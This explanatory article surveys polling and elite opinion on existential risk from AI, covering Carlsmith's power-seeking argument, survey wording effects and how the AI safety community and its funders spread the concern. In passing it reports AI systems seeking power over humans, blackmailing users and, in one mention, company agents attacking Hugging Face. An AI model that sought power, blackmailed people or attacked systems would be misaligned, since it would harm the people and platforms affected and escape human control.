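# Public and Elite Support for Concern about Existential Risk from AI

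## What it means to support concern about existential risk from AI

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Philosophers and computer scientists developed the idea over several decades, mostly out of public view. It has since spread to company boardrooms, newspapers, legislatures and election campaigns. Support for the concern is hard to measure because "support" can mean many things. A scientist who signs a public statement supports it, and so, in some sense, does someone who tells a pollster that AI frightens her and never thinks about it again.

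### The risk and the argument for it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) refined it to cover anything that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or permanently destroy its chances of a desirable future. Bostrom divided such disasters into four classes: humanity may go extinct, survive without ever reaching advanced technology ("permanent stagnation"), reach it in an irreparably bad form ("flawed realization"), or reach it in good order but later ruin its prospects. He noted that most discussion had dealt only with extinction. A survey question about "human extinction" would miss other outcomes that could fit his definition, such as a future in which people live under machines they can never overrule.

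In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out the argument for concern in six steps. First, by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build very capable AI systems that plan and act towards goals. Second, there will be strong incentives to build them. Third, it will be much harder to build systems whose goals match what people want ("aligned" systems) than misaligned ones that still look attractive enough to deploy. Fourth, some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people, because power is useful for reaching almost any goal. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence, and it doesn't require the systems to be malicious. Fifth, the problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power. Sixth, that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

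People who reject the conclusion dispute different steps of the argument. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, lists critics who doubt that anyone can build such systems by 2070, and others who deny that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe. He himself objects that even if power would help an agent reach its goals, it does not follow that the agent would pursue power by any means. He writes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he still would not rob a bank if he could get away with it.

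Risk scepticism is the view that existential risk from AI is negligible or not worth acting on. Hype scepticism is the view that companies and commentators oversell AI's abilities, profits or prospects. The two overlap at Carlsmith's first step, where someone who thinks AI is weak has a reason to think it harmless. Elsewhere they are separate views. Thorstad's objection, for example, does not depend on AI being weak.

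### Hearing, believing, ranking, acting

Suppose a woman named Dana once heard a podcast guest say that AI might wipe out humanity. She remembers the claim but does not believe it. If a pollster asked her what might one day end the human race, she would say nuclear war. She would therefore not count toward *unprompted awareness*, the share of people who name AI as a possible cause of extinction without being offered it as an answer.

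A year later, Dana reads that prominent AI scientists share the worry, and she changes her mind. When a second pollster asks whether she is worried that AI could threaten humanity, she says yes. Her answer adds to *prompted concern*, the share of people who say, when asked, that they are worried or think the risk is real. In November she votes based on rent and hospital staffing. The risk has low *salience* for her, meaning that many other issues matter more in deciding how she votes or where she puts her effort.

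Belief in the risk also comes in degrees, which a yes-or-no question doesn't capture. Carlsmith's rough estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* was about 5 per cent by 2070, and people would disagree about whether that counts as believing in the risk. How a person responds to a small probability depends on how bad the outcome would be. Bostrom supposed that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, each living about a century, which makes at least 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>-8</sup>, is then worth a hundred million lives in expectation. On this reasoning, someone can think catastrophe very unlikely and still rank preventing it above almost everything else.

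If the philosopher Derek Parfit was right, many people do not reason this way. Bostrom quotes Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought that most people see the larger difference between peace and the first war. He saw it between the two wars, because only the second prevents all future generations from existing. Dana could accept Carlsmith's 5 per cent estimate and still disagree with Bostrom about how high a priority the risk should be.

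Suppose AI does reach the top of that list. The two candidates in her district take the same position on it, no group meets in her town, and she sleeps during the day, so she does nothing. Her concern has not led to *mobilisation*, the step from holding a view to acting on it with others by voting, donating, protesting or joining a group.

Not everyone meets these four conditions in order. Dana might have signed a petition against a local data centre because she feared a higher electricity bill, at a time when she still thought human extinction from AI was just a film plot. Her signature would be an act against the AI industry, but it would not be evidence of her view of extinction. A good deal of political activity over AI is ambiguous in this way, and it is easy to count it twice, as anger at technology companies and as fear for humanity.

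### Elites and the public

Elites are people whose position lets them shape decisions or opinion, such as leading scientists, large donors, company heads, officials, legislators and editors. The public is everyone else. Sociologists sometimes distinguish the two by resources instead. In *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, McCarthy and Zald (1977) used "elite" for those who control large pools of resources and "mass" for those who control little beyond their own time and labour, though they acknowledged that the dividing line varies with the situation. The AI safety community is especially relevant here. It consists of the researchers, funders and advocates who organise around reducing extreme risks from AI. Its most influential members are elites by either definition, but many others are graduate students.

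Elite and public opinion can move separately partly because they rely on different sources. A minister or a donor can have a scientist explain the argument in person, but most voters learn about politics second- or third-hand through the news. Voters also judge by different standards. The political scientist John Zaller stressed in a 2012 essay that many citizens relate to politics through group interests, their own finances or one narrow issue they care about intensely, and pay little attention to the main debates among leaders.

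Some public opinions do not follow political leaders at all. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012) gives racism, fear of communism and hatred of taxes as American examples, and adds that politicians often follow opinions that polls have not yet picked up. President Kennedy believed in 1963 that voters would punish him for losing South Vietnam, although surveys at the time did not show such strong feeling. Leaders and voters also differed over AI in November 2025. President Trump was backing the industry and pressing to stop state regulation, while *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) reported that worry about unchecked AI was spreading among voters of both parties and that some of the president's prominent allies were turning against his policy. That worry included energy prices, children's safety and jobs, so the gap between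 leaders and voters was over AI in general and does not show how many of those voters feared extinction.

### Four ideas from social science

An *elite cue* is a signal from a trusted or prominent figure that people use to form a view on a matter they cannot judge for themselves. The standard account is Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. In his Receive-Accept-Sample model, people take in political messages according to how much attention they pay, accept those that suit their loyalties and come from sources they trust, and answer an interviewer's question using whichever accepted ideas come to mind at the time.

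As evidence, Zaller later pointed to a 2008 survey of American voters. Among the best-informed quarter, 84 per cent of those who wanted higher taxes on the rich also wanted few or no limits on abortion; among the others the figure was 27 per cent. Tax rates have no logical connection with abortion, so people seem to have taken both positions from the same leaders, though Zaller conceded that well-informed people might have reasoned their way to each separately. Leaders' cues seem likely to influence opinion on existential risk from AI, since very few people can check the technical claims. But Zaller also reported a finding by the political scientist Gabriel Lenz that partisans adopt their leaders' positions and then give those positions little weight when they vote, which weakens the account as a theory of politics. A cue may change what people believe, or at least how they answer a survey,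 without making the issue more important to them.

*Agenda setting* is the effect of news coverage on which issues people think are important, as distinct from what they think about those issues. In the founding study, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign and asked each to name the key issues, regardless of what the candidates were saying. They also measured how much space and time nine newspapers, magazines and television programmes gave to each issue. The correlation between prominent coverage and the voters' judgments was 0.967, close to the maximum of 1. However, the study compared the voters as a group with the media as a group, in one town and over a few weeks, and McCombs and Shaw said that such correlations do not prove that the coverage caused the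 judgments. For AI, agenda setting implies that heavier coverage could raise the issue's rank without making anyone more convinced that the danger is real.

*Framing* is usually defined as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more noticeable, and so promoting a particular account of what the problem is, what caused it, who is to blame and what to do (Entman, 1993). Suppose that a company releases a system that writes software better than most programmers. Different groups could describe the system accurately and still frame it differently. A union might present it as a threat to jobs, an industry-funded campaign group as a lead over China that regulation would erase, and a safety researcher as one more step towards machines that nobody can control.

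Sociologists call a struggle between competing presentations of an issue a framing contest. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) traced several of these contests through 371,312 newspaper articles, about 1.4 million Twitter posts and 57 interviews with people who work in AI. One of the three main disputes they found was over whether to slow AI development or speed it up. The posts came from verified accounts and the interviewees had attended professional events, so the study is better evidence of which frames are available than of which ones ordinary people have adopted.

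The last idea, *resource mobilisation theory*, is about why Dana worries but doesn't act. Earlier sociologists had tended to explain movements by the strength of people's grievances. McCarthy and Zald were willing to assume that every society always has enough discontent to supply a movement, so they had to explain why so few movements appear. They argued that movements need money, labour and organisation. Their example was the older Americans who lobbied for Medicare, the public health insurance programme. These people had a real need for affordable care, but they formed groups only after a bill was before Congress, and with the help of a lobbying group created by the trade union federation AFL-CIO.

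McCarthy and Zald separated *adherents*, who believe in a movement's goals, from *constituents*, who give it resources, and saw much of an organiser's work as turning adherents into constituents. This is hard because, as the economist Mancur Olson had pointed out, when a movement wins something that everyone will enjoy, each person does better by letting others contribute. Preventing human extinction is an especially clear example. McCarthy and Zald's theory also helps explain how a cause can thrive with few members, since a few wealthy sympathisers can pay a professional staff. They drew their cases mostly from American organisations of the left, and the pattern may not hold for other countries or causes.

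Movements need political openings as well as resources. In *Resource Mobilization Theory*, Jenkins (1983) gave more weight to political alliances and processes in explaining which movements succeed, and he accepted that people can sometimes mount disruptive protest without a formal organisation. An opening may be a close election, a split among those in power or a bill that needs votes. Dana's district had no such opening because its two candidates were indistinguishable.

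### Timeline

- 1950: The British mathematician Alan Turing predicts machines with the intelligence of an ordinary person. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, places the prediction among the roots of the modern debate.
- 1965: The statistician I. J. Good describes an "intelligence explosion", in which very intelligent machines design still more intelligent ones.
- 2002: Bostrom publishes the paper that introduces the term "existential risk".
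- 2005: Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, partly to study such risks, according to the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* entry.
- 2009: Researchers from the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, and from several universities present work at a conference in Barcelona. Eden, who organised the sessions, recalls no participant who thought AI risks safe to ignore.
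- 2014: Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* makes the case for concern at full length.
- 2023: The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, two nonprofits, publish statements on the dangers of AI, and leading AI researchers sign them.
- September 2026: Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, publishes the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He and Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, brief the UN Security Council on the risks, as the Associated Press reported.
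- November 2026: Candidates who favour stricter oversight of AI win several key races in the US midterm elections, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

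## What opinion polls show and why their figures differ

Pollsters asked Americans several times in September and October 2026 whether AI might end humanity. Their figures ranged from 17 to 73 per cent, depending on the question and which answers one adds together. The polls were at most about a month apart, so changing opinions can't explain much of that range.

### Four kinds of question

An open question offers no answers to pick from, so it can measure unprompted awareness. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* (existential risk) reports a series of surveys that use such a question. They are by the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that wants the danger to be better known. The Observatory asks people to list, in order of probability, three events that they believe could cause human extinction within the next 100 years. It counts a person as aware if AI is anywhere among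 the three, and accepts "robots" and "computers" but not "technology". The share of respondents counted as aware rose from 7 per cent in December 2022 to 12 per cent in April 2023, 15 per cent in April 2024, 24 per cent in December 2025 and 34 per cent in the latest wave, in 2026.

This is a fairly low bar, because someone can list AI third and think all three events very unlikely. Dana would have named nuclear war if a pollster had asked for a single answer, but would have had two more answers to give when asked for three.

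A forced ranking counts fewer people as concerned about AI because it leaves out anyone who thinks AI is dangerous but something else is more so. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities had Americans rank possible causes of extinction, and about 4 per cent put AI first, compared with the Observatory's 12 per cent that April. The ranking also doesn't show how likely people think extinction is, since a person could put AI first and still give it one chance in a million. The 4 per cent figure is now more than three years old and useful only as history.

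Other pollsters ask how large the risk is and offer a scale of answers. Public First, a London research firm, did this for the news outlet Politico on 13–15 September 2026. According to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17 per cent answered that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. These add up to 63 per cent, the figure in the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) also reported a majority. Without the moderate answers, the total is 37 per cent, which is less than a majority. It is hard to know which count is fairer, because one respondent may take "moderate" to mean a 2 per cent chance and another a 40 per cent chance.

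People can be concerned about AI even if they think a catastrophe is unlikely. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent, for example, could reasonably be very concerned. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38 per cent of Americans were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Another 14 per cent were not so concerned and 11 per cent not concerned at all. The phrase "could potentially threaten" is weak enough that respondents can agree with it without expecting anything to happen, which probably helps to explain why Quinnipiac's combined 73 per cent is higher than Politico's 63.

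In October, ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos asked people about a list of possible consequences of AI's growth, including human extinction. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that 33 per cent saw a high risk of extinction. More people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73 per cent), eliminating many jobs (65 per cent), leaving people unable to make their own decisions without it (62 per cent) and increasing economic inequality (54 per cent). Including extinction in such a list may lower its figure because respondents can compare it with other risks.

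| Poll | What respondents had to do | Sample | Who ran or paid for it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory, 2026 | List three possible causes of extinction, unaided | 300 US adults, online, from a site where people volunteer for studies | A nonprofit concerned about the risk | 34% list AI |
| Politico and Public First, September 2026, in Blaze Media | Choose how large the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 2,064 US adults, online | A news outlet | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
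| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Say how concerned they are that AI could threaten human survival | US adults, national poll | A university | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, October 2026 | Rate extinction as one of several risks | 2,545 US adults, from a panel recruited at random | Two news organisations | 33% high risk |

The prompted polls agree more closely than their headlines suggest if one compares only the stronger answers. In Politico's poll, 37 per cent saw a significant risk or worse; in Quinnipiac's, 38 per cent were very concerned; and in ABC's, 33 per cent saw a high risk. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, found that 27 per cent of voters called extinction from AI likely, though just 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues. These answers don't all mean the same thing, but it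 seems reasonable to say that between a quarter and two-fifths of Americans take the danger seriously when a pollster raises it. Another quarter to a third are more mildly worried, and the headline figures differ mostly in whether they include this group.

### Sampling error and volunteers

The Observatory's rise from 24 to 34 per cent looks large, but each wave had only 300 respondents. Suppose for a moment that both samples were random. The standard error of the difference (roughly, how far chance alone would typically push it) is then

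√(0.24 × 0.76 / 300 + 0.34 × 0.66 / 300) ≈ 0.037,

or 3.7 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 7 points, so the 95 per cent interval for the rise runs from about 3 points to about 17. Awareness very likely went up, but the data fit a small increase as well as a dramatic one. The same sum for the step from 12 to 15 per cent gives anything from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 8. The whole climb since December 2022, from 7 to 34 per cent, is much more secure, with an interval of about 21 to 33 points.

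The Observatory also suggests, more tentatively, that awareness is growing faster than in the previous two years. Awareness rose by 9 points in the 20 months between April 2024 and December 2025, or 0.45 points a month. If the latest wave came about nine months later, awareness has since risen by 1.1 points a month. The difference is about 0.7 points a month, with a margin of error of about 1 point, so the apparent acceleration could be due to chance.

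All of this assumed random samples, which the Observatory did not have. It recruited its respondents through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies. Such people probably spend more time online than most and may hear more about AI. A larger sample would not fix this bias. The bias affects the trend less than the level, provided that the same sort of people sign up each year. Even then, awareness could rise faster among Prolific's users if they took up AI faster than everyone else did. The Observatory itself writes that some respondents do not take the questions seriously, and it does not consider the 34 per cent very meaningful by itself.

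Ipsos recruits its panel at random instead of letting people volunteer. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, a reprint of the ABC story with its method note, gives a margin of error of 2 points for the full sample and 2.8 points for questions asked of only half of it. The ABC figure is the better guide to the level of concern, but it can't replace the Observatory's series because it doesn't measure whether people would have thought of AI unprompted.

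### What people want done

Most Americans want AI development to go more slowly, and far fewer want it to stop. When Quinnipiac gave respondents four options for what AI companies in the United States should do, 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated and 47 per cent chose to slow down. The remaining 23 per cent chose one of the other two options or had no opinion. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported the same preference for slowing over stopping, and also found that most people worried that AI models will act on their own to harm humans.

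Politico's poll asked people to choose between pausing and continuing development, with no option to slow down. Of those asked, 48 per cent chose a pause, 31 per cent chose to continue and 22 per cent did not know. Support for a pause fell between the 30 per cent in Quinnipiac's poll who wanted to stop and the 77 per cent who wanted to stop or slow down, probably because people who would have preferred to slow down were split between pausing, continuing and not knowing.

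Offering only two options can also skew the answers. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach that manages potential risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. It is easy to agree with a "careful" approach because doing so doesn't commit voters to a particular speed.

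Support for regulation is the most consistent result in the polls. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports two surveys of a randomly recruited panel. In February and March, 65 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and in June and July 68 per cent did. In October ABC and Ipsos asked a different panel nearly the same question, and two-thirds said the federal government was not doing enough. Support remained high when Quinnipiac mentioned a drawback in its question, with 86 per cent in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development and 9 per cent opposed. Asking people to choose between strict and minimal regulation lowers the figure somewhat. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026),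 59 per cent wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks and 25 per cent wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation.

Fear of extinction is only one of many reasons people want regulation. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covered a survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. About 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting the country's workers. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so, 52 per cent chose humans and 33 per cent chose AI agents. Some people who want regulation are optimistic about AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), 43 per cent of those who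 expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive thought the government had done too little.

It is less clear whom the public would trust to regulate AI. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and ABC found that 49 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI. *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 63 per cent lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Voters can therefore want strict rules while doubting that anyone in Washington will write good ones.

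### Polls that advocates pay for

Groups that campaign over AI commission many polls, but their polls do not always show more support than independent ones. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, which argues for stricter rules, reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June 2026. Majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach, and 86 per cent of respondents wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Quinnipiac, which has no stake in the matter, also found 86 per cent support, though for a different proposal, independent standards. Overwhelming support for safety rules is therefore not unique to advocates' polls.

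The gap is wider on a pause. The Future of Life Institute (2025), one of the nonprofits behind the public statements of 2023, found that just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe. A year later, after much more alarming news, Politico found 48 per cent support for a pause and Quinnipiac found 30 per cent support for a stop. The Institute's wording may account for a good part of the difference. "Until safety is proven" makes a pause sound temporary and sensible, and people can support both a pause and slower development if they do not have to choose between them. Nearly three-quarters of the Institute's respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, which is close to the 77 per cent in Quinnipiac's poll who supported stopping or slowing.

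Some questions are easy to answer yes to. In September 2025 the advocacy group Demand Progress asked whether AI could, in the next few years, "be used in ways that are dangerous", giving examples such as developing biological or nuclear weapons and blackmailing users. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) reports that 63 per cent of adults answered yes, 17 per cent answered no and 20 per cent were unsure. Politico's three answers also add up to 63 per cent, but the two questions have little in common. Someone who thinks terrorists might get help from a chatbot, but finds the idea of AI taking over absurd, should answer yes to Demand Progress' question.

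Polling technique matters less here than the sponsor's choice of which proposals to test. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) describes an online sample weighted by sex, race, education, age and 2024 vote, with a margin of error of 4.2 points, all of which is ordinary. But a group that asks only about popular safeguards will find high support without any dishonesty, and its report won't show how those safeguards fare against cheaper electricity or a lead over China. Independent pollsters also choose their subjects, as the Fox question about China illustrates, but their choices are less likely to favor the same side every time.

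### Party, age and use of AI

Democrats are generally more worried about AI than Republicans, but the size of the gap depends on the question. In the ABC poll, 40 per cent of Democrats, 34 per cent of independents and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. In the Politico poll, 17 per cent of voters on both the left and the right thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but 26 per cent on the left and 17 per cent on the right chose the next level down, a significant risk. Including those who saw a moderate risk, the totals were 72 per cent on the left and 61 per cent on the right.

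About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast. In Politico's poll, 58 per cent of voters on the left and 44 per cent on the right supported a pause. In Annenberg's summer wave, majorities of both Democrats (80 per cent) and Republicans (58 per cent) thought the government had regulated AI too little.

Some of the variation comes from how pollsters define a party. Politico sorted people by their 2024 presidential vote, which leaves out non-voters. Non-voters appear to have been much less sure of their views, since 22 per cent of the whole sample had no answer about a pause, compared with 16 per cent of voters on the right and 13 per cent on the left. Annenberg counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it. Its two publications give different figures for the share of remaining independents who wanted more regulation in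 the spring, 72 per cent in one and 61 per cent in the other, possibly because they sorted people differently.

AI does not yet divide the parties as sharply as older issues do. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have handled eight policy areas better or worse than President Trump. On AI regulation, 73 per cent of Democrats and 8 per cent of Republicans thought she would have done better. This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, and 24 per cent of all respondents expected the two to do about the same. Republicans may now be more confident in AI than Democrats. Rutgers found the opposite in late 2024, when 56 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest, but it reported that attitudes had since shifted along party lines.

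All of these pollsters interviewed Americans. Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax, and opinion may well divide differently in countries whose leader has not.

Younger adults are more pessimistic about AI than older ones. In the ABC poll, 65 per cent of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 40 and over. In Annenberg's summer wave, 47 per cent of adults under 30 expected AI to affect the country badly, compared with 30 per cent of those aged 65 or more. The age groups differed little on regulation, where 74 per cent of the youngest and 70 per cent of the oldest thought the government had done too little. These questions were about AI in general, so the results do not show that younger adults are more afraid of extinction.

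People who use AI heavily tend to view it more favourably. In Annenberg's summer wave, 29 per cent of heavy users expected AI to have a bad effect on the country, compared with 54 per cent of people who had not used it in the past month. But Rutgers found that daily users were almost as likely to be worried about AI as Americans overall (48 per cent compared with half). It is unclear whether using AI improves people's opinion of it, since people who dislike AI have a reason not to use it.

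### Whether opinion moved in 2026

The Fox News poll that Bevan reported in February found that six in ten voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly. In May, the Economist and YouGov found that 71 per cent of Americans thought its development was too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). AP-NORC's figure in October was 64 per cent. The apparent rise in concern in the spring and fall by autumn could be entirely due to differences between the polls, because the three pollsters asked different questions and Fox interviewed voters instead of all adults.

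Questions that the same pollster has repeated are much better evidence.

| Repeated question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI among three possible causes of extinction (Existential Risk Observatory) | 24%, December 2025 | 34%, 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
| AI's effect on the US will be negative (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 42%, February–March 2026 | 39%, June–July 2026 |
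| Government has done too little to regulate AI (same) | 65% | 68% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area (same) | 49% | 61% |
| Angry about AI (Rutgers University) | 19%, late 2024 | 30%, August 2026 |

Americans' general view of AI worsened, apparently before the summer. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) noted that the 55 per cent in Quinnipiac's March poll was already 11 points up on April 2025. The figure had barely moved by the September poll, despite a run of warnings about rogue AI agents. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes cooled in 2026 after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) described a spring survey by Chapman University in which fears about AI reached the top ten for the first time, with AI harming the political process third and AI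 hurting the economy seventh. The Rutgers question on anger also shows a clear increase, but its two readings are nearly two years apart, so the change could have happened at any point between them.

Annenberg's two waves are the most careful test of whether opinion changed, because the same 1,241 people answered both times. Neither the 3-point rise in demand for regulation nor the slight fall in pessimism was statistically significant. Opposition to local data centres rose by about 12 points (95 per cent interval roughly 7 to 17), so the survey could detect a large shift. Among Republicans, opposition rose from 39 to 54 per cent. Like the petition that Dana might have signed over her electricity bill, this change does not show what anyone thinks about extinction. The second wave also ended on 19 July, so it could not capture any reaction to the warnings that company heads gave in September.

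This leaves the Observatory's rise in awareness with little support from other polls, but it may still be real. People who already disliked AI could have added extinction to their reasons without changing their overall verdict, which would raise the Observatory's figure while leaving Quinnipiac's flat. The rise may also partly reflect the kind of people who sign up to Prolific. Repeating an open question on a randomly recruited panel would help to decide between these explanations.

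It is even harder to judge whether prompted concern about extinction rose in 2026. Quinnipiac compared its question about daily life with the March result but gave no earlier figure to compare with the 73 per cent. Politico asked its question in a week when Anthropic employees were warning publicly that AI could kill everyone, so its results reflect opinion at a time of unusual attention. Pollsters would need to ask the same question in a quieter month to find out how much of that concern lasts.

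## How the concern spread among scientists, donors and AI companies

Few influential people worried about existential risk from AI in the early 2000s. By late 2026, the heads of several large AI companies had publicly warned about it. The concern reached them in roughly four steps. A small community worked out the arguments online, donors paid for institutes and training, members of the community took jobs in AI companies and policy, and prominent scientists then supported the view.

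### A community that formed online

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that more efficient machines would bring "the dominance of the machine" nearer, as Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* recounts. Organised work began in 2000, when the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute. According to the history in Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, which is based on published documents, the institute first wanted to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outdo people at any cognitive task. It changed course in 2005, after its staff realised that such a system might wipe out humanity, and it is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

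Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking drew readers to a shared blog, LessWrong, where a subculture of self-described rationalists formed. In the 2010s they increasingly overlapped with effective altruism, a movement with roots in Oxford that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good.

In a 2024 study, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton examined how this community forms its beliefs. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography based on observing forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. The researchers found four activities through which the community recruits members and produces knowledge at the same time. A summary by Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, lists them as online community-building, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions.

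A computer science student could take part in all four activities. She might read an argument for extinction risk on a forum and take career advice from people who share the concern. She could then forecast when advances in AI will happen and how likely they are, or enter a competition that pays for good research ideas. If she later wrote a safety paper, she would probably post it on the forum, where the next student would find it. Ahmed and her colleagues argue that these activities reinforce one another, and that members who move into companies, universities and policy organisations keep the community's ideas in the global debate.

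They also noted that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, which could leave it with a single way of thinking. The Alignment Forum, a forum for specialists, admits people who have earned the trust of existing members, and a job in AI alignment is not enough. The ethnography is good evidence of how ideas circulate among members, but not of how true those ideas are or how many outsiders would have reached them anyway.

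### Donors and careers

Campos and Schiff describe 2015 as the year when large sums arrived. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the newly founded Future of Life Institute and joined Sam Altman, the investor Peter Thiel and others in pledging $1 billion to start OpenAI, then a nonprofit. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, began a programme on AI risk. It soon became the field's main funder and had given $330 million by 2023.

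The foundation has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Transformer, a news site whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reported in *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that the foundation had made more than $205 million in grants for work on advanced AI since January 2024. The two sums come to about $535 million, or roughly a fifteenth of the more than $8 billion that América TeVé's *El debut bursátil récord de Anthropic impulsa una ola filantrópica* reports the foundation has given to all causes since 2014. A modest share of one foundation's giving could dominate the field because few others were funding it. American federal agencies, for example, had little interest in funding alignment research.

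The grants paid for fellowships, internships, conferences, online courses and academic research. One programme, MATS, pairs beginners with experienced mentors. Its applications rose about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer compared its admission rate to Harvard's. Donors also support organisations that scrutinise AI companies. One of these, the nonprofit Redwood Research, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving and was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*).

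Members of the community were close to the AI companies from the beginning. Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, to Thiel, who became their first investor. The researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano attended OpenAI's founding dinner, and each later led its safety team. After 2020 Amodei left to start Anthropic. Christiano founded a research nonprofit that gave rise to METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

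Joe Carlsmith was working for Open Philanthropy when he published his six-step argument for concern. He had joined in 2019 to investigate the beliefs behind its choice of causes. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he announced that he was moving to Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude.

People in the community disagree about whether these ties have reduced the danger. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million. Critics think the money helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up the development they feared. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, perhaps a little later, and that the grant may have bought some influence over safety. The two sides disagree about what would have happened without the grant, which nobody can observe.

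The concern spread to law and politics later. For *Existential Advocacy* (Bliss, 2024), the law professor John Bliss interviewed 53 people and spent time inside the Legal Priorities Project, an organisation of lawyers concerned with the long-term future. He found that these advocates had developed what he calls a "priorities methodology", in which they used formal procedures to choose the goals and strategies that would do the most good and tried to correct for their own cognitive biases. Lawyers for social causes usually start with a group of people who have a grievance, whereas these advocates acted mostly on behalf of people not yet born. Bliss also described a norm of "supportive dissent", which fits poorly with the view that members of this community all think alike.

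Formal methods did not make it easy to win support for the cause. One interviewee said that lawmakers often asked how they could think about extinction with "so many crocodiles closer to the boat". Bliss's interviewees volunteered, and he studied one organisation in depth, so his findings are most reliable on how the advocates understood their own work.

### Why Hinton and Bengio mattered

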